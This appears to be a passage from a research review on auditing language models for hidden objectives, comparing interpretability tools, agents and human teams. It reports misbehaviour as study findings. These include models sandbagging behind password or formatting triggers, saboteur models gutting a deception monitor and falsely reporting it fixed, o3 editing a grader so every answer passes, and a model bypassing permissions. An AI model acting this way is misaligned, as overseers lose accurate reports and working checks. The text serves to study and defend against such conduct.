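The oracles did about four times worse on integrated training than on direct training overall, although the models behaved much the same. Szablewski and colleagues suggest that separate fine-tuning is easy to detect partly because its data has an unnatural style. A student model is trained only on its teacher's answers, which mostly read like ordinary answers, so it doesn't pick up that style.

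The logit lens results varied even more. The researchers applied the lens to the difference between each trained model and its original, and added up the probability it gave to words related to the behaviour. For the OLMo submarine models, the total at the last layer was 0.687 after fine-tuning on example conversations alone and 0.034 after integrated training. When the researchers did not subtract the original model, the highest total at that layer was about 0.00001.

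Integrated training gave the lowest or second-lowest oracle score in essentially every case, but it did not always make the behaviour hardest to find. In the OLMo model trained this way, the preference for Italian food was comparatively easy to find with the logit lens. The order of the other methods varied by behaviour and sometimes by base model.

Adding unrelated data, which Minder and colleagues recommended as a way to make model organisms more realistic, had no consistent effect either. In eight comparisons on OLMo, it substantially lowered the oracles' success in two, raised it in two and made little difference in four. The order of the training data probably doesn't explain these differences, because the results barely changed when the researchers shuffled the data for the cake-baking models and trained them again.

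A success rate measured on models trained with one method is weak evidence about models trained with another, and even weaker evidence about ordinary models. Szablewski and colleagues recommend including many training methods in benchmarks and not drawing conclusions from a single model.

The researchers' own models are very small, and a fondness for submarines is far simpler than a hidden objective. Integrated training also altered only one late stage of training. The researchers expect behaviours that arise earlier to be harder to detect, but have not tested this.

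### When training damages the target

Planting a behaviour can also make it harder to find. Wang, Bau and Wallace (2026), in *How to Train Your Model Organism*, point out that researchers usually check whether a model shows the planted behaviour but not whether it otherwise still works normally. Some published model organisms have lost general knowledge or repeat themselves in ordinary conversation.

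A later analysis covered 19 of the OLMo models from the previous study. The logit lens revealed more about the planted behaviour in models that had stayed closer to the original. Its results correlated with scores on a broad test of knowledge (0.76) and with conversation quality (0.61). If damage to a model makes a behaviour harder to read, a tool could do better on an ordinary, undamaged model than on a model organism.

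Results on a second set of models were mixed. Wang and colleagues trained versions of Llama 3.1 8B to show one of three biases in medical questions, such as choosing lower doses for Asian patients, and had an agent audit 163 of them. Among models with the racial bias, the Jacobian lens, a relative of the logit lens, revealed more of the bias in those that had kept more medical knowledge. Among models with a gender bias, it revealed less of the bias in those that were better at conversation.

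The tools' usefulness also depended on the bias. All three white-box tools helped the agent find the racial bias, but steering lowered its score on an age bias. These correlations do not show that the damage itself caused the differences.

To limit the damage, the researchers recommend averaging the trained weights with the original ones:

W = (1 − q) · W_original + q · W_trained

The value of q ranges from 0 for the original model to 1 for the fully trained one. In one model with the age bias, lowering q to 0.8 left the bias as frequent as before but brought the model's medical accuracy and the naturalness of its reasoning closer to the original's.

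One paper advises against mixing ordinary chat data into the training data, because its models picked up the chat data's formatting. After one such mixture, 11.1% of the models' written reasoning used bullet lists, compared with 1.5% for the original. An investigator could mistake this for a clue to the planted behaviour.

### Comparing white-box tools with simply asking

An agent with only black-box access found the medical biases more often when the target's reasoning mentioned them. This complicates any test of white-box tools. If the right prompt is enough to elicit an explanation of the target's behaviour, a tool may seem to help only because it leads the agent to that prompt.

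In *Pando*, Zhong, Muhamed and colleagues (2026) control for this by deciding in advance what the target model will reveal. They fine-tuned 720 copies of Gemma 2 2B, each to make yes-or-no decisions by a hidden rule. In one scenario, the model reads ten facts about a car, such as its colour and horsepower, and decides whether to buy it using a rule that depends on one to four of them.

The researchers trained a third of the models to give their true reasons after each decision, a third to give false reasons that cite only facts the rule does not use, and a third to answer without giving reasons.

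Every agent received the same ten examples of a model's inputs and decisions. The baseline agent received nothing else, and each of the others also received the output of one tool on those ten examples. GPT-5.1 used this material to guess the rule, and GPT-4.1 applied the guess to 90 new cases. The black-box tool was a prefill that began the target's answer with its decision and the word "because". The scores show how often the prediction matched the target's actual decision:

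| Information added to the ten examples | Target gives no reasons | Target gives true reasons | Target gives false reasons |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 75.0% | 73.0% | 75.0% |
| Prefilled explanation | 76.4% | 81.8% | 73.1% |
| Gradient attribution | 77.9% | 75.8% | 77.6% |
| Relevance patching (RelP) | 79.7% | 79.4% | 78.7% |
| Logit lens | 74.6% | 72.8% | 75.5% |
| SAE features | 74.9% | 72.0% | 74.9% |
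| Circuit tracing | 73.3% | 70.7% | 75.5% |

Asking the target for its reasons worked better than any white-box tool when those reasons were true, but when they were false, agents that relied on them did worse than agents with only the examples.

Zhong and colleagues also derive a limit on what a tool can add. Let D be the ten examples, V the target's explanation, W the tool's output, X a new case and Y the target's decision on it. For an ideal predictor,

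gain in accuracy from W ≤ √(½ · I(Y; W | D, V, X))

The term I is the conditional mutual information, which measures how much someone who already knows D, V and X can learn about Y from W. If the explanation states the whole rule, I is zero and no tool can help.

#### Where gradients help

Only gradient attribution and RelP, a refinement of it, clearly beat the baseline. Let Δ be the target's score for "yes" minus its score for "no", and eᵢ the list of numbers that represents the i-th token when it enters the network. The importance of a fact is then

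Σ ‖∂Δ/∂eᵢ‖

summed over the tokens that state the fact. A large value means that a small change to those tokens' numbers would shift the decision a lot.

The gain was about 3–5 percentage points. The tools helped more with identifying which facts mattered than with predicting decisions, because an agent that knows horsepower matters still has to find the threshold before it can predict a decision. When the target gave no reasons, RelP raised the agent's score for identifying facts from 61.6% to 78.4%. This score combines how many of the right facts the agent named with how few wrong ones it named.

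RelP improved predictions more for simple rules than for complex ones. When the target gave no reasons, RelP raised accuracy from 83.9% to 90.4% for rules that used two facts, but only from 57.2% to 60.8% for rules that used four. Always guessing the more common answer would have been right in no more than about 60% of cases, so even with the best tool, the agent did little better than that on the most complex rules. RelP helped most when there were few examples. With three examples instead of ten, it beat the baseline by about ten percentage points, unless the target gave true reasons.

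To see why the other tools failed, the researchers checked what the tools' scores depended on. For RelP, 56% of the variation in scores depended on whether the rule used the fact being scored. For the logit lens, only 2% depended on this, while 47% depended on which fact was being scored. For example, the lens might score colour highly in every model, including those that didn't use colour to decide.

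An AI research agent then spent about 25 hours trying to improve on these methods. It tested 78 versions and gained only one or two points over RelP.

These models, too, come from narrow fine-tuning, so the scores may not apply to ordinary models. The rules also depend on facts clearly labelled in the input, which provide a list of ten candidates that an auditor searching for a hidden objective does not have.

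Damage from training may explain some of the failures. When Wang and colleagues tested 80 of the published car-buying models, conversation quality had fallen to 86% of the original model's, and the naturalness of their reasoning to 47%. They planted the same rules again with DPO, which did less damage. Results from the logit lens improved most on the models whose knowledge and conversation recovered most.

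### Explaining behaviours that nobody planted

Another approach is to study the odd things that ordinary models already do. Nobody knows the true cause of these behaviours, so an explanation cannot be checked against a known answer. Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026), in *Would This Change Your Answer?*, instead judge an explanation by whether it helps someone predict what the model would do if the prompt were different, a test called counterfactual simulatability.

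Gemma 3 27B misread the function randomNum(max, min), which multiplies a random fraction by max, rounds down and adds min. With the inputs 10 and 2, it returns whole numbers from 2 to 11. Gemma answered 2 to 9, apparently because a parameter called "max" looks like an upper limit. If that explanation is right, renaming the parameters should prevent the mistake. Gemma misstated the range in 26 of 30 answers with the original names and in one of 30 with the names "a" and "b".

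An automated system called CHIVE (Counterfactual Hypothesis Investigation Via Edits) carries out such investigations in four steps:

1. **Sample.** The target answers each of several thousand prompts 30 times. Most of the prompts come from real conversations between users and chatbots.
2. **Screen.** Claude Opus 4.6 reads the answers and picks out unexpected behaviours that appear in at least 30% of them. It also writes a yes-or-no question for recognising the behaviour, which stays the same for the rest of the investigation.
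3. **Investigate.** An agent edits the prompt, usually in 10 to 15 different ways, and has the target answer each version another 30 times. A separate model applies the yes-or-no question to every answer.
4. **Verify.** A judge scores from 1 to 10 how well the experiments support the agent's explanation. The system keeps investigations that average at least 8.

The explanations may still be wrong or incomplete, so Karvonen and colleagues do not use them as the correct answers in their tests. They use the measured effects of the edits:

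change = | rate after the edit − rate before the edit |

Each investigation yields up to four claims that a particular edit changes the behaviour's rate by at least 30 percentage points. To leave a margin for chance, the researchers count a claim as true only if the measured change was at least 50 points and as false only if it was at most 15, and they discard the rest. Renaming the parameters changed the rate by 83 points, so the claim about that edit counts as true. The false claims are also plausible, because the investigating agent chose to test those edits.

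The researchers also removed claims with vague causes, edits that changed several things at once, and results they could not reproduce, leaving 1,294 claims about Gemma.

#### Why the tools did not help

A second agent, the predictor, then received a transcript and a claim and estimated the probability that the claim was true. Some predictors could also use an activation oracle, a natural language autoencoder (NLA) or an SAE up to five times. They could not edit the prompt or steer the target, because that would come close to running the experiment whose result they were supposed to predict.

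The score is the chance that the predictor gives a randomly chosen true claim a higher probability than a randomly chosen false one, so guessing would score 0.5:

| Predictor | Transcript only | With activation oracle | With NLA | With SAE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.814 | 0.810 | 0.808 | 0.812 |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.819 | 0.810 | 0.812 | 0.809 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.793 | 0.784 | 0.654 | 0.746 |

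No tool improved any predictor's score, and two tools made Gemini's considerably worse. The result was the same for a second target, Qwen3-8B, and when the researchers allowed more tool calls. It also held after Claude Fable 5 spent a night trying to improve each tool's instructions and settings.

The predictors did use the tools' output. In the case of the misleading parameter names, the NLA described the model as "likely generating a random integer between min and max", which helped the predictor conclude that the names had caused the mistake. The predictor had to work out that connection itself, because the description only mentioned the names and the range, which were both already visible in the transcript.

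This was typical. Of 479 true claims about Gemma, only three had NLA descriptions that explicitly stated that the edited feature caused the behaviour. Weaker clues appeared for 47% of true claims and 30% of false ones, but adding them to a prediction based on the transcript raised its score by only 0.001.

In other cases, the same kind of inference misled the predictor. A user asked what goals streamers set on Twitch, a video site, and Gemma looked up the goals of a channel called "xqc", which the user had not mentioned. Gemma had copied the name from the prompt, where it appeared only as the default setting of an unrelated tool. But xqc is a famous streamer, and the NLA's descriptions were about famous streamers. The predictor therefore attributed Gemma's choice to xqc's fame and lowered its estimated probability that changing the default would matter from 0.56 to 0.32. In fact, changing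 the default eliminated the behaviour. The descriptions may have been accurate about what Gemma represented but still suggested the wrong cause.

When the NLA changed a predictor's answer, it usually changed it to "no effect". With the NLA, accuracy fell from 73% to 63% on true claims and rose from 74% to 81% on false claims, so the two changes roughly cancelled out.

Karvonen and colleagues also trained target models to make these predictions about themselves. Training improved the predictions substantially, to about the level of Claude Opus 4.8 reading the same transcripts. To check whether the models were using knowledge of their own workings, the researchers trained Llama 3.1 8B on the same data about Qwen3-8B, and Qwen3-8B on the data about Llama. Each model was predicted as well by the other as by itself, so there was no sign that a model had better access to the causes of its behaviour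 than an outsider.

### How much the CHIVE result proves

CHIVE differs most clearly from an auditing game in where the cause of the behaviour lies. In a game, a white-box tool can succeed by revealing a concept that appears nowhere in the conversation, such as a secret word or a belief about reward models. In CHIVE, the cause is usually something in the prompt, which the predictor can read. A hidden objective from ordinary training would be in the weights, like a planted one. CHIVE does not test whether the tools could reveal such an objective, and the results on integrated training suggest that it might be much fainter than the planted ones.

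CHIVE also did not test gradient attribution, which did best in *Pando*. A gradient estimates the effect of a small change to the input, so it suits this kind of question better than a description of the model's state does. But using gradients would come close to breaking CHIVE's rule against interventions.

In a post about the study, Karvonen and colleagues also caution that most of CHIVE's behaviours are fairly simple, such as a coding mistake or an odd choice in a story. A more sophisticated behaviour, such as writing code to fool a grader, may have a clearer representation inside the model. They still find it discouraging that the tools did not help even with simple causes.

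Anyone able to sample from the target could also find CHIVE's answers by editing the prompt and seeing what changes. Internal tools may matter most when this is impossible. For example, if an auditor suspects that a model behaved well because it silently recognised a test, there may be no way to edit the prompt that removes this recognition and changes nothing else. CHIVE can't show how the tools perform in such cases because it needs a measurable answer. Still, if the tools fail on questions with checkable answers, there is less reason to trust them on the rest.

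Some researchers defend these tools as a source of hypotheses, which an auditor can then test by other means. Karvonen and colleagues examined four cases in which Fraser-Taliente and colleagues had used NLAs to generate hypotheses, including Claude's Russian replies to English messages. They gave Claude Opus 4.1 and 4.5 a description of each behaviour, without the cause, and asked ten times for five possible explanations. Both models had finished training before the NLA paper appeared.

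In every case, the cause reported in the paper was among the first three guesses at least six times out of ten. For the Russian replies, Opus 4.1 included it all ten times and Opus 4.5 six times. This suggests that a capable agent can often think of the right explanation without the tool and needs more help choosing between explanations. But there were only four cases, and the people who wrote the descriptions knew the answers. Each case also started from a behaviour that somebody had already noticed. The researchers accept that tools may still help find unknown behaviours in a fine-tuned model or flag unusual transcripts in a large collection.

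### Claims about motives in system cards

This matters because Anthropic uses such tools in its system cards, the documents that developers publish with new models to describe the models' abilities and safety test results. Karvonen and colleagues cite statements from recent cards, such as "the model viewed its permissions bypass as a legitimate strategy".

This statement is about what the model believed, and it is reassuring only if it also implies that the model would not have bypassed the permissions had it thought that doing so was wrong. That is a prediction about what the model would do in other circumstances, and in CHIVE the tools did not help with predictions of that kind.

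Researchers often examine a model's activations after it has acted. If those activations represent a past deception, that does not prove the model intended to deceive.

Karvonen and colleagues still think the tools are valuable because they provide evidence about internal states that no other method can. They advise treating causal claims based on tool outputs as only suggestive, and testing them where possible by changing the prompt or the activations. They also suggest that system cards distinguish between what a reader could learn from the transcript and what only the tool revealed. Most case studies don't include this comparison, so readers usually can't tell how much the tool added.

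To test whether the model bypassed permissions because it considered the bypass legitimate, an auditor would have to change that belief and see whether the model still went ahead. A prompt that calls the bypass forbidden would change the belief, but it would also give the model a new instruction to obey. If the model then stopped, the auditor would not know whether the changed belief or the instruction was the reason.

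## Success rates of agents and human teams compared

Three of the four human teams identified the hidden objective of Anthropic's reward-model sycophant. The company's agent did so in 13% of single runs, and in 42% of attempts when an outer agent had ten reports to read. The teams and the agents worked under different rules, and four teams are too few to give a reliable success rate, so these figures do not establish that people are much better at this work.

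| Investigator | Date | Access to the model | Success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human teams | Early 2025 | Three teams had weights and training data, one had chat only | 3 of 4 |
| Single agent | July 2025 | Chat, training-data search, interpretability tools | 13% |
| Outer agent with ten reports | July 2025 | The same | 42% |
| Newer agent with a natural language autoencoder (NLA) | May 2026 | Chat and internal activity, no training data | 12–15% |
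| Newer agent with other interpretability tools | May 2026 | The same | Under 3% |

### Different players, different rules

Each human team had several specialists who could divide the work, argue about the evidence and spend hours or days on it, whereas each run was one agent working alone for three to eight hours. The outer agent is closer to a team because it draws on ten agents, but those agents could not share findings while they worked.

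Access also differed, as the table shows. The comparison otherwise favoured the agents, because Anthropic had developed its agent on the same game and the agents' winning condition was easier than the teams'. Under the teams' condition, the agents' 13% success rate would probably have been lower.

### How much three wins in four can prove

Suppose every human team had the same chance, p, of winning. The exact 95% interval for p runs between two limits. At the lower limit, three or more wins in four would happen only 2.5% of the time. At the upper limit, three or fewer would happen only 2.5% of the time:

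4p³(1 − p) + p⁴ = 0.025, so p ≈ 0.19

1 − p⁴ = 0.025, so p ≈ 0.99

The human success rate could therefore be anywhere from about 19% to 99%. The teams' results are still enough to distinguish them from a single agent run, because teams with a single run's 13% success rate would win at least three times out of four less than 1% of the time. The results are not enough to distinguish the teams from the outer agent, because teams with its 42% success rate would win at least three times out of four about 20% of the time.

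One team had only chat access, much less than the others had, so the teams did not have equal chances. Excluding that team leaves three wins in three games, with an interval of 29% to 100%, which still includes 42%. The chat-only team lost its only game, which is compatible with any success rate up to 97.5%.

No human team could examine the model's internal activity without also having its training data, so there is almost no human success rate to compare with that of the May 2026 agents. The 2025 agent is not a fair comparison either, because its scaffold and grader were different. To set up the newer grader, two of the researchers writing on the Transformer Circuits Thread marked 22 reports by hand and adjusted the grader's instructions until its marks agreed with theirs. The gap Anthropic reports between agents with and without an NLA is more informative because the agents were otherwise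 identical.

*Split Personality Training* reached a much higher figure, 96% accuracy, on the open replication of the sycophant, but this measures something different. The method adds a second, honest persona to the model, which reviews each answer after the model has given it. It is a detector trained for this purpose, and it does not have to plan an investigation or name an objective. The paper contrasts its 96% with a figure of nearly 0% from Anthropic, which is probably how often the replication mentioned reward models when questioned.

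None of these results measures false alarms. Every model in the hidden-objective game had a hidden objective, so suspecting every model would not have hurt a player's results.

### Human auditors and harmless models

A game that the UK AI Security Institute ran with the research group FAR.AI included harmless models. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) describes how a human team tried to tell which of five models were sandbagging, or deliberately doing worse on tests than they could. Three or four people made the models, and another three or four audited them. The auditors had 160 person-hours before they were allowed to train the models, and another 80 after.

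The two sandbagging models, Cedar and Oak, were versions of Llama 3.3 70B. Cedar imitated the much weaker Llama 3.1 8B on many tasks unless a secret password came before the system prompt. Oak underperformed only on hacking exercises, and only when its tool list had the usual four-space indentation.

The builders gave two of the harmless models odd habits to attract suspicion. Baobab overused double negatives, and Maple sometimes switched to Greek, Chinese or Arabic while reasoning. Yew was a copy of Llama 3.1 8B with extra layers that did nothing, so that it looked like a larger model.

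The auditors estimated the probability that each model was sandbagging. An estimate counted as correct if it was at least 90% for a sandbagging model or at most 50% for a harmless one.

| Model | Truth | Probability after first phase | Probability after second phase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cedar | Sandbagging on many tasks | 25% | 96% |
| Oak | Sandbagging on hacking exercises | 93% | 49% |
| Baobab | Harmless | 92% | 92% |
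| Maple | Harmless | 91% | 49% |
| Yew | Harmless | 95% | 95% |

The auditors were right about one of the five models after the first phase and two after the second. They would have been right about three if they had called all five harmless. They may have exaggerated their confidence, since the rules required at least 90% confidence for a sandbagging model to count as caught, but their first report did recommend Cedar as the only model fit for release.

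Even their correct verdict on Oak was partly luck, because they were more confident that it was sandbagging on a set of reasoning problems (92%), where it was not, than on the hacking exercises (75%), where it was.

Yew was Llama 3.1 8B with padding, and the auditors had the original model as a reference they knew to be harmless. They still found Yew suspicious when it repeated commands that had already failed, because they expected a model of its apparent size to do better.

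#### The ten methods

Taylor and colleagues assessed ten methods, three of them only after the game, when they knew the answers.

| Method | Result, including false alarms |
|---|---|
| Reading test transcripts, by hand and with AI agents | Found nothing suspicious about Cedar and some signs in Oak; often raised false alarms |
| Prompting for better performance | Improved harmless models about as much as sandbagging ones |
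| Having the model write the user's messages | Sandbagging models incriminated themselves no more than harmless ones |
| Deception probes | Gave high scores to Cedar but failed on Oak; double negatives set them off in Baobab |
| Sandbagging probes (after the game) | Detected Cedar on some tasks and missed Oak |
| Adding noise to the weights (after the game) | Slightly improved performance on sandbagged tasks, but often on others too |
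| Sparse autoencoders (after the game) | Showed features for errors, hedging and refusal; a refusal feature was also prominent in the original Llama |
| Training on one example from the same test | Restored full performance in both sandbagging models; also improved some harmless ones |
| Training on a different test | Improved Cedar across tasks but not Oak on the hacking exercises; also improved the reference model |
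| Training the model not to refuse requests | Improved no model and made most test scores worse |

AI agents contributed to the false alarms. One agent read Baobab's transcripts and reported strong evidence of sandbagging. It suggested that Baobab's score of 49.9% correct might be deliberate because it was so close to 50%. It also treated garbled arithmetic as a sign of intent, but an agent looking for sandbagging can interpret almost any mistake that way.

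The auditors would have done better to trust the probes than their own judgement. Cedar's deception scores were high on many tasks, more consistently than any other model's. But the auditors could not tell whether the probes had learned to recognise deception, and they relied more on prompting, which misled them.

Noise helps to find sandbagging if it disrupts whatever holds the model back. The researchers measured

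improvement ratio = highest accuracy at any noise level / accuracy without noise

The ratio averaged 1.094 on tasks where a model was sandbagging and 1.038 on tasks where it was performing well. The difference is small, and some improvement is likely even if the noise doesn't help, because the highest of several scores will often beat a single score by chance. In models that were sandbagging only because they were prompted to, the ratio was typically about 2.

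Training on a single correct example was the most useful method. It led the auditors to change their minds about Cedar, and it would have raised Oak's score on the hacking exercises by 35 percentage points, but they ran out of time before trying it there. False alarms would still have been a problem, because the same training also raised the score of Baobab, a harmless model, by 10 points on difficult science questions. It brought most models close to a perfect score at tic-tac-toe too, because the opponent always played the same way and the models could copy the winning moves.

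#### What the result says about human auditors

The study had only one human team and ten models, five of them from a practice game, which is too few for a reliable detection rate. In the practice game, the auditors caught one of two sandbagging models, were moderately suspicious of the other and cleared all three harmless ones, using only 40 person-hours. The sandbagging models had learned from examples produced under instructions to do badly, and sometimes made obviously deliberate mistakes. The harmless ones had no distracting habits. The way the builders made the models therefore seems to have mattered more than the time spent auditing them.

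The task also differs from finding a hidden objective. In *Auditing games for sandbagging paper*, Taylor and Bloom write that auditors in the earlier game had to choose among possible hypotheses, whereas their own auditors had to weigh the evidence for a hypothesis they already had. A person could be good at one task and bad at the other.

Real sandbagging might be easier to catch. These models had learned directly when to underperform, while a model that started sandbagging by itself might have to reason about when to do it, and an auditor could read that reasoning. However, such a model might also resist the training that restored Cedar's performance. The AI Security Institute's *Auditing games for sandbagging detection* adds that the more promising methods need deeper access than outside testers often get.

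### A person working with an agent

The January 2026 audit of overt saboteurs was much more successful. Treutlein and colleagues gave a human auditor five versions of Claude Sonnet 4.5, three of which they had trained to sabotage Anthropic. The auditor had two hours and classified all five correctly, putting the probability of being a saboteur above 97% for each saboteur and below 50% for each harmless model.

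An agent, Anthropic's internal version of Petri, did most of the work. It held about 2,100 test conversations, starting from about 700 seed instructions, and a person then examined its reports and transcripts. In one conversation, the target model had to repair a crashing program that monitored other AI models for deception. The model replaced the detection rules with empty lists and reported that it had fixed the monitor.

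By itself, the agent exposed only one of the three saboteurs in its summary or average scores. It almost always flagged the sabotage correctly in individual conversations, but lost that evidence when it combined thousands of them. The harmless models in this test also behaved erratically, so the other two saboteurs' averages did not stand out. The human auditor found those two by reading the highest-scoring conversations, including those that scored high for bizarre behaviour.

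The outer agent in the hidden-objective game had a similar weakness with its ten reports. In both cases, agents found the evidence but failed to recognize that it mattered.

The saboteur audit was easier than the sandbagging game in several ways. The researchers had not trained the three saboteurs to hide. Two had learned to sabotage under instructions to be subtle, but they still did so openly some of the time. The saboteurs also sabotaged some programming work unrelated to Anthropic, which gave the auditor more chances to see it. Some revealed their aim in private reasoning or after a prefill, and the auditor also found openly destructive actions by all three. A model that recognised the audit and behaved well throughout might have passed.

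The sample is again tiny, and tossing a coin for each of the five models would get them all right one time in 32. The auditor, Samuel Bowman, caught all three saboteurs, which gives an exact 95% confidence interval of 29% to 100% for the detection rate. He cleared both harmless models, but the interval for the false-alarm rate still reaches 84%. Bowman also does this job in Anthropic's real audits, so another person might do less well.

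The agent would have succeeded alone if the researchers had compared the saboteurs with the released Sonnet 4.5, which behaves much better than any of the five models. Whether an audit needs a person may therefore depend on how strangely the harmless comparison models behave.

### What agents and people each do better

Agents are much easier to measure. To estimate a success rate of around 50% to within 10 percentage points, at the usual 95% level, takes

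n = 1.96² · 0.5 · 0.5 / 0.1² ≈ 96 games

If each game took a human team 240 person-hours, as the main sandbagging game did, 96 games would take about 23,000, or more than 11 years of full-time work for one person. Each game on the same model would also need a new team, whereas copies of an agent can start fresh and run in parallel. In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri and colleagues ran their agent more than 11,000 times.

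People seem better at keeping track of a long investigation. The evidence for this is weaker, because it is mostly Anthropic's impression of its own agents, though the 781-turn run is consistent with it. But people can hold on to wrong ideas too, as the auditors in the sandbagging game did when they kept their false suspicions of Baobab and Yew through both phases.

*How good are slop vestigators* compares agents with people on a long investigation, although the investigation didn't involve access to a target model. Human researchers had studied logs from a German wiki that a group of OpenAI's agents had used as a message board. Twelve AI models received the same logs and had up to two hours to work out what had happened. Each model's score depended mainly on how many of 38 findings from the human report it included, and partly on the quality of its summary.

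The best model, Claude Opus 5, averaged 51.5%, although a weaker model took over some of its runs after Opus 5 refused to continue. More time usually raised scores. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 29% with ten minutes and 48.6% with two hours.

These scores do not mean that the agents were half as good as the people, because the human report served as the answer key and the agents earned nothing for correct findings that the people had missed. The agents also had to keep their reports to 3,000 words, while the relevant part of the human report ran to about 9,000, including quotations. However, the agents' task was easier in one respect, since they received logs that had already been collected and did not have to notice that evidence was missing or ask for more.

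GPT-6 Astra also found more than it managed to use. It scored only 38.4%, partly because it was poor at choosing what to report. When the researchers asked for 5,000 words, its coverage of the findings rose by six percentage points.

In the fairest comparison of people and agents so far, MAIA and human experts with the same tools did about equally well at labelling neurons, a much smaller task than searching a model for hidden objectives.

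### False alarms and the work of checking

If people have to check what an agent finds, the number of false alarms determines how much work the agent saves. Hall and Thompson (2026), in *How reliably can AI audit AI?*, tested AI models on reading other agents' logs. People had already labelled the logs, so the researchers could count both missed cases and false alarms.

In one log, OpenAI's o3 had to write a program for a competition and edited the grading function so that every answer would pass. Every reader recognised this as cheating. When the researchers allowed false alarms on 5% of harmless logs, the best readers caught nearly all such cheating and about 80% of sandbagging.

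These results are not comparable with the 13% from the hidden-objective game, because a log already contains the misbehaviour and its reader knows what kind to look for. An investigator of a hidden objective has to think of a situation that brings out the behaviour, and then explain it. Most of the sandbagging in these logs also came from models instructed to sabotage their work. In the sandbagging game, such sabotage seemed easier to catch than imitation of a weaker model.

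A false-alarm rate of 5% can still produce a great deal of work. Let b be the share of logs with real misbehaviour, s the share of those that the reader catches, and f the share of harmless logs that it flags. Then

share of alarms that are real = s·b / (s·b + f·(1 − b))

With s at 80% and f at 5%, a reader of 10,000 logs would give these results:

| Logs with misbehaviour | Real cases caught | Cases missed | False alarms | Share of alarms that are real |
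|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 (10%) | 800 | 200 | 450 | 64% |
| 100 (1%) | 80 | 20 | 495 | 14% |
| 10 (0.1%) | 8 | 2 | about 500 | 1.6% |

At the lowest rate, a person would have to check about 60 alarms for each real case. A stricter reader would raise fewer false alarms but miss more of the cases. Hall and Thompson conclude that the readers they tested are not suitable where it is essential to catch nearly every case, but are very useful for estimating how common misbehaviour is. The formula suggests why. If the reader flags a share A of all logs, then

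b = (A − f) / (s − f)

An auditor can use this to estimate b without knowing which alarms are real. For example, if 12.5% of logs set off an alarm, about 10% contain misbehaviour. But when misbehaviour is very rare, a small error in f can be larger than b.

Checking can also miss mistakes that several agents share. In *Automating ML for Science* (2026), auditors from three model families read 40 logs of agents doing scientific machine-learning work, and none of the auditors flagged any log. People then examined 15 audit reports and agreed with all of them, which is still compatible with an error rate of about 22%. Agreement that logs are clean also gives little information about how often the auditors would catch a subtle cheat.

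The independent evaluator METR faced this problem in August 2026, when it investigated about 1,300 transcripts from OpenAI agents involved in an attack on Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models. Many of the transcripts were millions of tokens long, and Hall and Thompson recount that METR spent about $400,000 on AI models to analyse them. METR warned that its analysis agents may have made errors nobody caught, and that GPT-5.6 Sol often accepted the point of view of the agent whose transcript it was reading. If an agent misses something for this reason, a person who checks only the conversations it flagged would not find out.

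### What a fair comparison would hold equal

For a fair comparison, people and agents would have to audit the same models, with the same access and the same information about them. Even the background material could affect the result. *Audit tools of the trade* (2026) reports how realistic an AI auditor's test scenarios were with different kinds of context. For scenarios about cheating on tasks, with Grok as the auditor and DeepSeek as the target, the average realism score was 6.78 with no context and 8.27 with a real codebase. For scenarios about flattery, the context made little consistent difference. A study that gave people a codebase and agents a one-line description would be comparing the context as well as the investigators.

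A fair comparison would need models that researchers had not used to develop the agent, and whose hidden objectives neither the human teams nor the agent's underlying AI model had read about. Some of the models should be harmless, and neither the teams nor the agent should know how many. A judge should score every report by the same rule, without knowing whether a person or an agent wrote it, and count false accusations as well as correct answers.

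Equal effort is harder to define, because an hour of an agent's time costs far less than an hour of an expert's. One solution is to give both sides the same deadline and budget, and let each spend the money as it likes. The agents could use theirs for many parallel runs, so their final pooled answer would be compared with the human team's. Any time people spend checking that answer should count towards the agents' costs.

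AuditBench gives each agent the same token limit and number of runs, but Sheshadri and colleagues tested no human teams and included no harmless models.

Its 14 behaviours could help with the problem that people cannot replay a game once they know the answer. A team could audit 14 models, each with a different behaviour, provided nobody told it the answers along the way. If it succeeded on seven, the confidence interval for its success rate would be 23% to 77%, so a precise estimate would still need several teams. Some teams could work with an agent, which would show how much the people and the agent add to each other's results.
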